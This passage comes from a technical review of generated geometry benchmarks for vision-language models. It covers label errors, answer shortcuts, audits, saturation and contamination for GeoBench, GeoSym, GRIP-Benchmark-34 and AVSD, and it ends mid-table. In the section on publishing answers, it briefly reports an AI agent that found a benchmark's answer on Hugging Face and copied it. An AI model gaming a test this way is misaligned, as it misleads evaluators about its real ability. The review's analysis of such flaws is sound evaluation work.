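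Without the images, the same models scored 19% to 24% on structural perception, so the negations didn't help them guess. Looking for the word "not" wouldn't identify the negations, because some premises state that three points are not on one line, and their negations state that the points are. But wording and correctness may still be linked. Molmo, an open model, scored 12.6% with the images, too far below chance to be bad luck. It must have tended to choose a kind of statement that is usually wrong, and a model trained on the engine's output could learn to avoid such statements.

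Sub-goal decomposition may have a shortcut too. The wrong options include some of the required statements, so those statements tend to appear in several options, while the other derived statements come from a large pool and seldom repeat. A solver could pick the option whose statements recur most often. Feng and colleagues did not test this.

Removing the images made little difference on the four remaining tasks, since the text describes the whole construction. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 75.0% on sub-goals without the image and 77.0% with it. DeepSeek-R1, which takes no images, scored 82.0%, behind only o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These four tasks make up 718 of the 1,021 items, so about 70% of GeoBench tests reasoning about geometry described in words.

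### Solutions that the labels leave out

The example above has a shorter proof that OM ⊥ AC. O is equally far from A and C, and so is M. All points equally far from A and C lie on one line perpendicular to AC, so OM is that line. This proof uses one of GeoBench's rules and doesn't require O to be the midpoint of AB.

The labels change with the proof. The premise "O is the midpoint of AB" is necessary in the first solution, so it could appear as a wrong option in irrelevant premise filtering. But the shorter solution doesn't require it, so the item would have two right answers. In theorem selection, the rule about equally distant points could be labeled "unused" even for a solver who had just used it.

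By default, TrustGeoGen keeps only the first derivation it finds for each statement. It can also keep every derivation, and Fu and colleagues use that mode when generating faulty branches to make sure that no branch ends at a step in another solution. GeoBench defines the labels for its other tasks from a single solution path. Even keeping every derivation would not add solutions by trigonometry, areas or coordinates, because the 42 rules don't cover these methods.

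Eight doctoral researchers and PhD candidates cross-checked the answers, but Feng and colleagues don't say whether they looked for other solutions. Human experts, who made no mistakes on perception or sub-goals, scored only 77.5% on irrelevant premises and 56.7% on theorem selection. Ambiguous labels could explain the lower scores, but so could long and tedious problems.

Some items also have faulty wording. In one of the six printed examples, the task is to find what is needed to show that "Angle FDF equals angle IDI". Each angle starts and ends on the same line, so both are zero in any figure and the claim needs no premises. The conclusion of another example, "Angle IBI equals angle JCI", is false as written, because angle IBI is zero and angle JCI is not, since J, C and I are not on one line. The engine probably derived sensible statements and garbled the names of the angles when it turned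 them into English.

### True steps presented as mistakes

Faulty branch localization has a different problem. Every step in a faulty branch follows from the premises, and the branch is faulty only because it leads away from the goal. The printed prompt, however, presents it as the work of someone who "made a mistake during the process". Feng and colleagues found that models mostly searched for a false deduction instead of a step in the wrong direction. A model that does this will find nothing, so scores near 25% are to be expected. People scored 52.9%, so the task can be understood, but the models' scores are weak evidence of whether they can notice and abandon an unproductive line of reasoning.

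This is also the task on which chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before answering, consistently lowered scores. Feng and colleagues tested it on GPT-4o and several Qwen models. It helped slightly on structural perception, irrelevant premises and sub-goals, and had mixed effects on numerical perception and theorem selection. They suspect that the erroneous reasoning in the faulty-branch prompts misleads the models, but that reasoning contains no false statements. The models already scored at chance without chain-of-thought prompting, and reasoning at length about which deduction is false, when none is, could easily lower their scores further.

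*Milestones over Outcome* (2026) uses problems from a TrustGeoGen-style engine and checks whether a model's solution reaches a sequence of numerical sub-goals. It rewards the model for reaching them in reinforcement learning. The problems have no answer options, so a model can't eliminate wrong ones. But a model that finds another valid solution could skip one of the expected values and lose credit for it.

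## GeoSym: exact answers, and one engine for training and testing

A deductive engine like GeoBench's can prove that two lines are parallel but has trouble computing the area between a circle and a triangle. The engine in *GeoSym127K* works from coordinates, as VisOnlyQA's does. It stores each coordinate as an exact expression, such as 3√3/4, instead of a rounded decimal such as 1.299.

The GeoSym team released the engine's output in May 2026 as training data and as a test called GeoSym-Bench. A small model trained on the data scored higher on the test than much larger commercial models.

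### Growing a figure from points

Only points have coordinates in GeoSym. Segments and arcs just refer to the points they connect. The engine does its algebra with SymPy, a Python library that manipulates formulas, and builds a figure as follows:

1. It picks a base shape, such as a circle, triangle, trapezoid or regular polygon.
2. It picks a shape already in the figure and an operation that its grammar allows for that type of shape. The grammar is a list of which construction may follow which. A circle can get a smaller circle with the same centre or an inscribed polygon, for example, and a triangle can get an altitude or a median.
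3. It solves equations to find where the new lines and arcs cross the old ones, stores the crossings as new points, and rejects invalid or collapsed shapes.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, for up to five rounds in the hardest tier. It also adds extra lines, such as perpendiculars and diameters.

Each object's level is one more than the highest level among the objects it came from. The engine favors high-level objects when generating questions, so that a solver has to retrace the construction.

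Levels count construction steps, though, and a solver may not need them all. In one published item, an equilateral triangle is inscribed in a circle of radius 3, the engine shifts the triangle three units to the left, and the solver must find the area of the shifted copy. The shift doesn't change the area, so one formula gives the answer, 27√3/4. The engine's difficulty score for this item is 6.12, higher than about 70% of the dataset.

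### The area of a shaded region

Crossing lines enclose regions that no single construction step created. GeoSym finds these regions by drawing the figure in black on white without labels, grouping connected white pixels into enclosed patches, and matching the edge of each patch to the nearest stored segments and arcs. If the matched segments and arcs form a closed loop, the engine can shade the region and generate a question about its area.

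The engine starts by treating every side of the region as straight and applies the shoelace formula, which gives the area of a polygon from the coordinates of its corners:

A_poly = ½ |Σ (xᵢyᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ₊₁yᵢ)|

For each side that is really an arc, it then corrects for the sliver between the arc and the straight line. With radius r and central angle θ in radians, the sliver has the area

½ r²(θ − sin θ).

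The engine adds this if the arc bulges out of the region and subtracts it if the arc cuts in.

The figure with the triangle in the circle also contains a smaller circle of radius 3/2 with the same centre, which touches each side of the original triangle at its midpoint. Take the region in the top corner, between two sides of the triangle and the small circle. With the centre at (0, 0), its corners are A = (0, 3), M = (−3√3/4, 3/4) and N = (3√3/4, 3/4). The three terms of the shoelace sum are 9√3/4, −9√3/8 and 9√3/4, so

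A_poly = ½ × 27√3/8 = 27√3/16.

The arc from M to N has radius 3/2 and a central angle of 120°, or 2π/3. Its sliver has the area

½ × 9/4 × (2π/3 − √3/2) = 3π/4 − 9√3/16.

The arc cuts into the region, so the engine subtracts the sliver:

27√3/16 − (3π/4 − 9√3/16) = (9√3 − 3π)/4 ≈ 1.5409.

As a check, the triangle minus the small circle has area 27√3/4 − 9π/4 and consists of three such corners. Dividing that area by three gives the same number.

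If the engine rounded every intermediate result to two decimals, as GeomVerse's worked solutions do, the polygon would have area 2.93 and the sliver 1.37. The answer would then be 1.56, which is 1.2% too high. Each area is off by less than 1%, but subtracting one from the other magnifies the relative error.

GeomVerse's 3% tolerance would accept any answer from 1.495 to 1.587, including π/2 ≈ 1.571, which a solver could reach by a wrong method. GeoSym accepts an answer only if SymPy can simplify the difference between it and the stored answer to exactly zero. This rule excludes close but wrong answers like π/2, but as stated it also rejects the rounded value 1.5409, which a correct solver might well give.

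### How often the teacher model was right

The dataset has 51,480 figures and 127,364 questions in three tiers. A teacher model, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-235B, turned the engine's record of each construction into a written problem and then tried to solve it from the text and the figure. The team kept the model's solution for training only if the final answer matched the engine's.

| Tier | Figures | Questions | Teacher's answer matched | Share |
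|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | 20,177 | 41,844 | 23,440 | 56.0% |
| Hard | 23,410 | 60,157 | 23,835 | 39.6% |
| Expert | 7,893 | 25,363 | 8,302 | 32.7% |
| All | 51,480 | 127,364 | 55,577 | 43.6% |

If the team had used the teacher's own answers as ground truth, more than half of them would have disagreed with the exact ones. *Euclid-Omni* (2026), which presents another geometry engine, reports a similar check in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 69.6% of 1,000 generated problems. When the engine supplied the solution and Gemini only put it into words, every instance was consistent with the ground truth. The 69.6% and GeoSym's 43.6% come from different models and problems, so they don't show which engine makes harder problems.

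The type of question mattered a great deal. On the Expert tier the team also tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro:

| Question | Teacher, Entry | Teacher, Expert | Gemini 3 Pro, Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area of a whole shape | 77.6% | 64.9% | 70.2% |
| Perimeter | 77.0% | 59.4% | 65.6% |
| Angle | 68.6% | 61.8% | 73.0% |
| Length | 51.8% | 26.9% | 47.3% |
| Area of a shaded region | 39.9% | 16.7% | 31.3% |

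Shaded regions are the hardest, perhaps because a solver has to trace the boundary in the picture before applying any formula. Some failures may instead come from the problem texts, which the teacher wrote. A garbled description of the construction would lead any solver to a wrong answer.

Keeping only matched answers also skews the training data towards easier problems. Entry questions make up 33% of the dataset but 42% of the matched solutions. A matching answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. In one solution, the teacher described the problem as contradictory, reinterpreted the arc as a half circle of length π, and then gave the correct answer, π/6, without explanation.

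### When a language model writes the problem

Some generators rely more on a language model. In *VeriGeo* (Duan, Liu and Xia, 2026), the model writes the problem, a list of drawing steps and a solution, which then go through three checks. First, a program runs the drawing steps and tests whether each claimed relation, such as three points lying on a line, holds within a tolerance. Another program then turns the conditions into equations and looks for a figure that satisfies them all. Finally, a language model looks for contradictions and unsupported steps.

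Duan and colleagues gave five models 450 attempts each, with one chance to repair a failed problem:

| Model | Passed at once | Passed after repair | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.2% | 36.0% | 9.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | 20.2% | 39.1% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 38.2% | 30.7% | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.6% | 32.4% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 2.4% | 9.6% | 88.0% |
| **Average** | **29.0%** | **25.8%** | **45.2%** |

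The checks can reject a good problem because the model drew it wrongly, and they can pass a faulty one because the last check relies on a language model's judgement. The approach does offer variety. In samples of 100 problems, Duan and colleagues counted 354 geometric concepts for VeriGeo and 116 for GeomVerse, although a language model did the counting.

*Synthesizing Multimodal Geometry Datasets from Scratch* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches in a dataset called GeoCode. A symbolic engine generates each problem's basic structure, and a language model adds the numbers and wording. The checks accepted 18,176 of 35,297 candidate problems (51.5%). Most rejected problems had inconsistencies between the statement, reasoning and answer.

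### Reading an audit that found no errors

Ten mathematics experts audited 1,000 GeoSym items and found no faulty figures or wrong answers, but the full dataset could still contain some. If a share p of all answers were wrong, a random sample of 1,000 would contain no wrong answers with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This probability falls to 5% at p ≈ 0.003, so the audit is compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.3%, or about 380 of the 127,364 questions. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives approximately the same limit.

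Other methods, such as the Wilson interval for proportions, give slightly different limits. Duan and colleagues report a Wilson interval that goes down to 96.3% for a result of 100 out of 100. The same method applied to GeoSym's audit allows an error rate of up to 0.38%. GeoCode's audit also found no errors, but it covered only 1% of the data, or about 180 problems, so up to about 1.7% of the data could be faulty.

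These limits assume that the reviewers caught every error and that the sample represents the whole dataset. The second assumption is doubtful for GeoSym. The experts also passed 98.4% of the teacher's written solutions, but the teacher answered more than half of all questions incorrectly, so the solutions they read must have come mostly from questions it had solved. If the whole sample came from those questions, the audit provides little evidence about the other 71,787, where the engine is the only support for the answers.

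The sample could also miss rare kinds of error. If 5% of the items had an unusual type of region, the sample would contain about 50 of them, and finding no errors among those 50 would still allow an error rate of about 6% for that type.

### Saturation of the established tests

The GeoSym team tested models on MathVista, MathVerse, MathVision and We-Math, four established collections of maths problems with pictures. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 79.5%, and Qwen3.5-397B, an open model that Alibaba released in February 2026, averaged 87.5%.

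These averages leave some room for improvement, but the leading models are now hard to tell apart. In a comparison published by Alibaba Cloud, Qwen3.5 scored 90.3% on the 1,000-item version of MathVista and Kimi K2.5 scored 90.1%, a difference of two questions. Small models are close behind. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, reports 85.7% for a version with 9 billion parameters. All three scored far above the crowd workers' 60.3%.

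Models have also reached about the human level on GeoQA. Lin and colleagues measured 92.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 91.9% for GPT-5, against 92.3% for the students in the original study. Models can still improve on Geometry3K, where the same two scored 77.0% and 79.0%.

*MMGist* (2026) measured saturation question by question across 18 general image benchmarks. It first removed questions that models could answer without the picture, then had 12 models answer each remaining question eight times. Dropping every question with an average accuracy above 90% cut the pool from 13,785 to 8,831.

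Generated tests can saturate as well, since putting new numbers into the same questions doesn't make them harder. The best DynaMath score in 2024 was 64.8%, below the student average of 77.3%. Alibaba Cloud's table now lists 86.8% for GPT-5.2, 86.3% for Qwen3.5 and 85.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, presumably as average-case accuracy.

### Scores on GeoSym-Bench

GeoSym-Bench consists of 511 items that the experts chose from the 1,000 they had audited, favouring crowded figures, complex shaded regions and long solutions. The published results are:

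| Model | Correct | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on GeoSym data | 96 | 18.79% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80 | 15.66% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 75 | 14.68% |
| Doubao-1.8 (ByteDance) | 59 | 11.55% |

There appear to be no published scores for later models.

The trained model's lead over Gemini is 3.1 percentage points. If the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 2.4 points, so a lead of this size could easily be due to chance. If both models had solved at least 55 of the same items, the lead would be too large to put down to chance, but the team doesn't report how many they both solved.

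The team also doesn't report what the 8-billion-parameter model scored before training, so the table can't show how much the training helped. Qwen3-VL-235B, a much larger model from the same family, scored 14.68%, which suggests the smaller model scored below that before training.

### Training and testing with one engine

GeoSym filters its training data to remove images that match test images, questions nearly identical to test questions, and items whose construction closely resembles that of a test item. This addresses item leakage but not engine leakage, because the training and test items still share the same base shapes, grammar, question types and answer format. The paper acknowledges this limit, calling GeoSym-Bench an in-domain test and making no claim about other kinds of geometry problem.

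GeoCode shows how large the effect of a shared engine can be, because Lin and colleagues report scores from before training. They held out 268 problems built from unseen skeletons and fine-tuned a small Qwen3-VL model on the rest:

| Test | Before | After fine-tuning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoCode, held-out problems | 17.9% | 26.5% | +8.6 |
| Geometry3K | 58.6% | 60.1% | +1.5 |
| GeoQA | 83.2% | 84.2% | +1.1 |
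| MathVista | 83.2% | 84.5% | +1.3 |
| MathVerse | 63.3% | 65.1% | +1.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 45.8% | 57.3% | +11.5 |

Reinforcement learning then raised the score on the held-out problems to 37.7%, 4.5 points below GPT-5's 42.2%. On Geometry3K, the fine-tuned model was still 19 points behind GPT-5. The two models look much closer in ability on GeoCode than on Geometry3K.

The gain on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, is an exception and may reflect real progress on long solutions. But an older model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, gained only 0.9 points there and lost 3.4 on MathVista.

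*Enhancing Geometric Perception in VLMs via Translator-Guided Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar result for figure reading. Ordinary fine-tuning on generated diagrams often brought little or no improvement on 100 diagrams that people had collected from public sources. Reinforcement learning on the same task helped more consistently.

### GeoSym's gains on outside benchmarks

The GeoSym team tested its trained 8-billion-parameter model on the four established benchmarks, with one copy trained on Entry data and another on Hard data:

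| Benchmark | Before | Entry data | Hard data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 75.8% | 76.6% | 76.6% |
| MathVerse, vision only | 38.3% | 60.5% | 60.4% |
| MathVision | 54.5% | 53.5% | 54.2% |
| We-Math | 55.3% | 59.3% | 61.5% |
| **Average** | **55.9%** | **62.5%** | **63.2%** |

About three quarters of the average gain comes from MathVerse, where the untrained model scored surprisingly low. The team notes that Nvidia measured nearly the same score with the same testing toolkit, so the low score isn't an error in their own setup. But the untrained model scored 76% on MathVista and only 38% on MathVerse, so it may have trouble with the format of MathVerse, which training could fix without improving its geometry. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which didn't trail the larger models in its family in this way, gained only about 6 points on MathVerse.

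The other changes were modest, with scores rising 4 to 6 points on We-Math and about one point on MathVista, and falling slightly on MathVision. The reported scores are slightly inflated because they come from the best of four training lengths, chosen by results on these same benchmarks. Still, training on GeoSym data worked better than training on TrustGeoGen data, which lowered the same model's average to 40.3% in the team's tests.

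The team trained only the language model and left the vision encoder unchanged, which was also enough for most of InternVL2-8B's gains on VisOnlyQA.

### What else a low score may reflect

Gemini 3 Pro scored 15.66%, far below its 79.5% on the established tests, and weak reasoning is only one possible reason for the gap.

The experts deliberately picked difficult items, so a score of 15.66% partly reflects how strict their selection was. Gemini solved 43.6% of the whole Expert tier and 31.3% of that tier's questions on the area of a shaded region.

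**Unusual figures.** Expert figures can have up to 50 points and 80 lines, often in stacks of shifted or shrunken copies of one shape, with labels such as I₂ and M₀. Few textbooks contain figures like these, so a model that handles ordinary diagrams well could fail here because it has not been trained on enough similar ones.

Under the stated rule, a correct decimal counts as wrong, as does an answer the program can't extract from the reply. The matching procedure used to filter the training data also rejects an answer if the comparison takes too long. Equal expressions can look very different, as √(5 + 2√6) and √2 + √3 do, and longer exact answers can be written in more ways.

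For Gemini 3 Pro, the GeoSym team measured 73.8% on We-Math and 83.4% on MathVision, while Alibaba Cloud lists 86.9% and 86.6%. For Qwen3.5, the two sources differ by less than 3 points on both tests. The team's setup may have put Gemini at a disadvantage, and the same could have happened on GeoSym-Bench.

The score of Qwen3-VL-235B, the teacher model, is also puzzling. Most of the solutions in the audited pool must have been correct ones that it wrote, yet it solved only 14.68% of the 511 items drawn from that pool. Either the experts read solutions for only part of the pool, or the model was tested under different conditions, for example without the full description of the construction.

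The two Gemini failures that the team prints, however, are mistakes in reading the figure, and no change to the matching rule would make either answer correct. In one, Gemini took the crossing point I₂ to be the corner A and answered 8 instead of about 7.64. In the other, it placed two midpoints on the wrong segments, did the algebra correctly from there, and got about 2.18 instead of 1.34. Two examples can't show how common such mistakes are among Gemini's 431 wrong answers, and without a human score on the 511 items, it is also unclear how well a careful person would do.

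## GRIP-Benchmark-34: the errors a generation engine makes

One mistake in the code that computes a generated test's answers can spoil hundreds of items. Most teams report only that their final check found no faults. *GRIP-Benchmark-34*, a suite published on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, is a useful case because its developer also describes the bugs.

As of September 2026, the suite has 34 generators, 100,000 images and 500,000 questions. The topics range from crossing lines and angles to gear trains and clock faces. Each image has five questions. Level 1 asks for one visible fact, and level 5 asks about a hypothetical change or what follows from the figure. The developer tested no models and no one else appears to have published scores, so the difficulty of the questions for current models seems to be unknown.

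### Logic, definition and rendering errors

One logic error occurred in a generator that draws coloured routes between lettered points and asks which letter has the most routes. An early version of its code counted a route only for the letter where it started. Suppose the routes run from A to B, A to C, C to B and D to B. B has three routes, but none of them starts there, so the code would pick A, which has two. The developer corrected the count and regenerated the affected questions without needing to change the images.

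Another generator draws a net, a flat arrangement of six squares that folds into a cube. The level 4 question is about how two faces of the folded cube relate, but some of the stored answers were based on which squares touch on the flat net. For example, if squares A, B, C and D are in a row, with E above B and F below B, then A and E do not share an edge on the net but do on the cube. Every cube net has five shared edges and the cube has twelve, so seven pairs of adjacent faces look separate on the net. The old version also offered "neither" as an answer, although any two faces of a cube are either adjacent or opposite.

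This confusion produced 452 wrong labels, about 15% of the 3,000 questions at that level, so a perfect solver would have scored 84.9%. A model that looked only at the flat net, without folding it, could have been marked correct on some of the questions that the perfect solver lost.

**Rendering.** A third generator draws objects with shadows and asks about the direction and height of the light. An object of height h, lit from an angle θ above the horizon, casts a shadow of length

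h / tan θ.

An object 2 units high therefore has a shadow of about 3.5 units when the light is at 30° and 2 units when it is at 45°. In the early images, the shadows were small blobs the same colour as the object, and they did not reliably show the stored length or direction. The stored numbers were consistent with each other, but a solver who saw only the picture could not recover them.

In StateSight, Lin describes the image and label as aligned by construction, because one stored state produces both. The shadow bug shows that this holds only if everything the question depends on is visible in the rendered image.

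Other developers make these mistakes too. *Reasoning Core* (2026) audits the 105 puzzle generators in Reasoning Gym, a collection of text problems, and lists major defects in 13. One generator draws rectangles out of text characters, and the task is to count them. Its stored answer is the number of rectangles it inserted. If two of them overlap at a corner, their borders enclose a third, so the stored answer is 2 but the drawing contains 3.

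### What each check can catch

The developer of *GRIP-Benchmark-34* uses four kinds of check:

| Check | Logic error | Definition error | Rendering error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate validator that recomputes the answers | Yes | Only if it uses the right definition | No |
| Program that measures the final image file | No | No | Yes, for the features it measures |
| Rejection of ties and degenerate figures | Only where no single answer exists | No | Only cases such as clipped shapes |
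| Human inspection | Yes, if the reviewer solves the item | Yes, if the reviewer solves the item | Yes |

Each dataset has its own validator, a program that recomputes the answer from the scene data without using the stored one. A validator can catch a bug like the one in the route counter, because a second program is unlikely to leave out the same end points. Errors like those in the cube net are harder to catch, because if one person writes both programs and misunderstands what counts as a neighbour, both will give the same wrong answer. A manual review, rather than a validator, found the incorrect cube-net labels. All 34 validators now find no mismatches, so the generators and validators agree, but they could still share a mistake.

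A faulty validator can also accept an answer that doesn't solve the problem. One Reasoning Gym generator produces integration problems and sometimes stores the unevaluated integral as the solution. The checking program differentiates it, gets the original function back and accepts it.

One way to test a validator is to plant errors. *A-RSI* (2026), which describes a system that generates its own visual training tasks, planted four defects in each of 1,000 tasks: a changed answer, a changed question, an altered image file and an incomplete one. The system's checks found all 4,000. Planted errors only test for the kinds of error that somebody thought of, and the paper cautions that the result does not prove every question is unambiguous.

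Detecting rendering errors requires a program that analyses the finished picture. For shadows, the program measures where each one starts and ends, how wide it is and whether it touches the object's base. The developer added these measurements in a first round of repairs, but the shadows' direction and extent were still hard to see, so in a second round the developer made them dark grey on a lighter floor. The validator reported zero mismatches both before and after the colour change.

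A generation engine needs a rule that rejects ties and degenerate figures. Without the route from C to B in the example above, A and B would have two routes each and the question would have no single answer. The engine now asks a different question in such cases. Another Reasoning Gym generator has a rule that is too weak. It gives all but one of the angles of a convex polygon and asks for the missing one, checking only that this angle is positive. A four-sided figure with angles of 40°, 50° and 60° passes the check, but its fourth angle would be 210°, and no convex polygon has an angle above 180°.

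People can catch all of these errors, but they can check only a few items. The release includes a review set with 15 images from each of the first 29 datasets, 435 in total. A random sample of 15 has a 91% chance of containing at least one wrong item if 15% of the items at a level are wrong, as with the cube nets, but only a 14% chance if 1% are wrong. The reviewer also has to work out the answer from the picture before looking at the stored one, as the experts did in the *GeoSym127K* audit, because someone who sees a plausible answer first may accept it without working out how the cube folds.

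### Questions with the same answer every time

Six of the suite's 170 question levels (34 datasets with five levels each) have the same answer for every image, which makes them useless as tests even though the answers are correct. These questions include how many faces a cube net has (always six), which direction meshed gears turn (neighbouring gears always turn in opposite directions), and whether a solid stays closed after one of its faces is removed (it never does).

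On another eleven levels, the constant-answer baseline is between 60% and 89.5%. The highest of these is for a level 2 question about polyhedra. Together, the 17 levels contain 47,000 questions, and always giving the most common answer gets about 38,900 of them right. This strategy adds 7.8 points to an average over the whole suite without using any images.

The skew also distorts comparisons between levels. Seven of the 17 questions are at level 5, which is meant to be the hardest. Giving a constant answer to each of those seven adds about 16 points to the level 5 average, while doing the same for the only level 4 question on the list adds 1.8. A model could therefore seem to handle hypothetical changes better than ordinary multi-step problems when it has only learned which answers are common.

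The developer recommends reporting accuracy above the baseline. The usual way to put this on a common scale is the chance-corrected score

(accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

which is 0 for a model that always gives the most common answer and 1 for a perfect one. Suppose a model scores 85% on both of the last two cube-net levels. After the repair, level 4 has equal numbers of "adjacent" and "opposite" answers, so its baseline is 50% and the corrected score is 0.35/0.50 = 70%. At level 5 the baseline is 78.8%, and the same 85% becomes

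(0.85 − 0.788) / (1 − 0.788) = 0.062 / 0.212 ≈ 29%.

*Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025) uses the same formula but replaces the constant-answer baseline with the accuracy of random guessing. The two corrections give the same score when the answers are balanced. If the level 5 question has two options, correcting for random guessing would give 70% again and hide the skew.

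The correction magnifies sampling error because it divides by a small number. With all 3,000 level 5 questions, the standard error of the 85% is about 0.7 points, and that of the corrected score is about 3 points. With a sample of 100 questions, the corrected score has a standard error of about 17 points, so it isn't very informative. A negative score also doesn't prove that a model can't read the figures, since a model that solves 75% of the items by reading them, with no preference for the common answer, gets −18%. For the six constant levels, the formula divides by zero, so the only sensible option is to drop them.

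Balancing the answers in the engine avoids all this, as the negated questions in VisOnlyQA do for true-or-false items. But some questions can't be balanced, such as how many faces a net of a cube has, because the answer is always six.

### Shortcuts in balanced answers

A benchmark with a low constant-answer baseline can still have other shortcuts. CV-Bench, whose questions are built from templates, asks which of two objects in an image is closer. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, found that books were the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mentioned them, and a bookcase in none of the 42 that mentioned one. A model that has learned this pattern can answer nearly all of those questions from the text alone, even if the correct answers are evenly split among the options over the whole test.

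To measure such patterns, the team trained a text-only model on four fifths of a benchmark's questions and answers, tested it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every question had been used for testing. The model's score rose by 13.1 points on CV-Bench and by 17.9 points on VSI-Bench, a template-based test about videos of rooms, where the answer to over half of the counting questions is 2.

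Training on an engine's output can teach a model the same patterns. When Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 new questions from the VSI-Bench templates, its score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 without them. Most of the gain may therefore have come from better guessing rather than better vision. The GeoSym and GeoCode teams, whose models improved after training on their own engines' output, did not report a test of this kind.

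*GRIP-Benchmark-34* checks for such patterns with Cramér's V, a measure of association that is 0 when a feature of an item is unrelated to the answer and 1 when it determines the answer. The check can find a link between, say, the number of gears and the answer, but only for features that someone thought to include.

Wrong answer options can also give the answer away, as *ReSTI* (Sun, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2026) shows in an audit of STI-Bench. STI-Bench has 2,064 five-option questions about real videos, with answers derived from 3D measurements stored with the footage. The audit first found a definition error much like that of the cube nets. One task asks how far the camera turned between the start and end of a video. The stored answers measured the angle in a vertical plane, which mixes in up-and-down tilt, instead of along the floor. For one video, the stored answer was −163°, while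 the turn along the floor was +147°.

The team recomputed all 185 answers of this task. In an early revision, it placed the four wrong options 7.5° and 15° to either side of the right one. If the right answer was 40°, the options were 25°, 32.5°, 40°, 47.5° and 55°, in some order. Choosing the middle value solved 179 of the 185 questions, and choosing the option nearest to the options' average direction solved all of them. Every label was now correct, but the questions could be answered without the video. Always choosing the same letter would not have revealed the problem, because the team assigned the letters independently. The options are now irregularly spaced, and the right answer is equally often the smallest, the largest or in between, so choosing the middle value scores 20.0%, the same as guessing.

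### Publishing the answers

*GRIP-Benchmark-34* makes more public than most benchmarks do. The default download pairs each image with its question and correct answer, and a second download contains the scene data from which the engine computed the answers. Separate files contain only the questions, for testing. The developer warns that giving a model the scene data would invalidate the test.

Open answers let other people find mistakes. The team that audited STI-Bench needed the stored answers and the original measurements, but not the code that had connected them. *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark, keeps its scored items private and publishes only examples. Its developers acknowledge that this prevents independent researchers from rerunning the exact items to replicate a score. It also prevents outsiders from checking those items for wrong labels.

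Publishing a benchmark openly exposes it to contamination. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined 20 benchmarks in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* and found that some base models (models before any fine-tuning) reproduce complete test questions and reference answers. Giving those items no credit substantially lowered some models' scores and changed their ranking.

A model with web access can look up the answers without having memorised them. *Glasseek* (2026) describes an AI agent that, while answering a question from a web-search benchmark, found a Hugging Face dataset entry, noted that it might contain the answer, opened it and copied the answer. The *GRIP-Benchmark-34* answers are also on Hugging Face, so models should take this test without internet access.

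The release also includes the generators, so an evaluator can create new items with new seeds instead of using the published ones, as with DynaMath. The new items need the same checks as the old ones, including recomputed constant-answer baselines.

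## AVSD and RealityBench: do generated images predict results on other images?

People test models on generated diagrams mainly to predict how they will do on other images, such as exam pages and students' sketches. Models should at least rank in the same order on both. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026), a study of tests built from synthetic faces, treats this as the minimum for a synthetic benchmark. The same order is enough for choosing between two models, but judging whether a model reads figures well enough to mark homework also requires similar scores on both kinds of image.

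### Same order, different scores

Researchers usually measure agreement in order with Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which the GeoBench team used to compare its tasks with exam problems. Suppose four models take one generated test and two exam tests:

| Model | Generated | Exam 1 | Exam 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 90% | 90% |
| B | 30% | 85% | 60% |
| C | 20% | 60% | 85% |
| D | 10% | 55% | 55% |

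Number the models from best to worst on each test, and let d be the difference between a model's positions on two tests. For n models without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

The generated test and exam 1 rank the four models in the same order, so every d is 0 and ρ = 1. But each model scores 40 to 55 points higher on exam 1, so the generated scores are poor estimates of the exam scores. On exam 2, models B and C swap ranks, so the squared differences add up to 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

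Four models are too few to show much. They can be ranked in 24 orders, and 4 of those give a ρ of 0.8 or more, so two unrelated tests would agree this well one time in six.

Even with more models, a high ρ can reflect general ability, as with GeoBench's correlations. *SYNCR* (2026), a generated test of comparing several videos, ranked 17 open models in much the same order as two tasks with real footage did (ρ = 0.86 and 0.92). The values fell only to 0.78 and 0.87 after the team accounted for model size. The team warns that general skill at understanding video could produce this agreement even if SYNCR missed the particular skill it was meant to measure.

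### How AVSD makes its three sets

The Atomic Visual Skills Dataset (AVSD) allows this kind of comparison for plane geometry. Chae, Yoon and colleagues released it in May 2025 with the paper *Decomposing Complex Visual Comprehension into Atomic Visual Skills for Vision Language Models*. They divide the reading of plane figures into 36 basic skills, such as judging angles, counting, and seeing that two lines are parallel or that a line touches a circle. The dataset has 13,188 items in three sets.

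The handcrafted set has 5,163 items, each written by one person and accepted only if three others could solve it and agreed on its difficulty. Even the hard items should take a person less than a minute.

The generated set has 5,400 items, 150 per skill, which an engine produced in the style of textbook figures. The team programmed about a dozen kinds of task for each skill and modelled most of them on handcrafted items. To test length, the engine might place a circle and some segments at random on a blank page, label them with random letters, and generate a question about whether one segment is longer than the radius. It keeps points and letters from crowding each other and picks one of at least five wordings for the question.

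The restyled set has 2,625 items and starts from figures of the same kind. A program extracts the edges of each figure, and an image-generating model paints a new picture along those edges, following one of 130 text prompts. A prompt might ask for a diagram on a blackboard with a tray of chalk. A filter discards pictures whose edges differ too much from the original figure's. The program adds the letters last because the image model might garble them. The team dropped the colour skill from this set because repainting often made those questions unclear.

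There is little evidence on how well people do. The authors solved 1,080 of the generated and restyled items and got 99% right. In the other 1%, parts of the figure overlapped too tightly or the restyling had removed something essential. The handcrafted set has no separate human score. Three people had to solve each item before it was included, so a score from the same people would be close to 100%.

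### AVSD scores

| Model | Handcrafted | Generated | Restyled |
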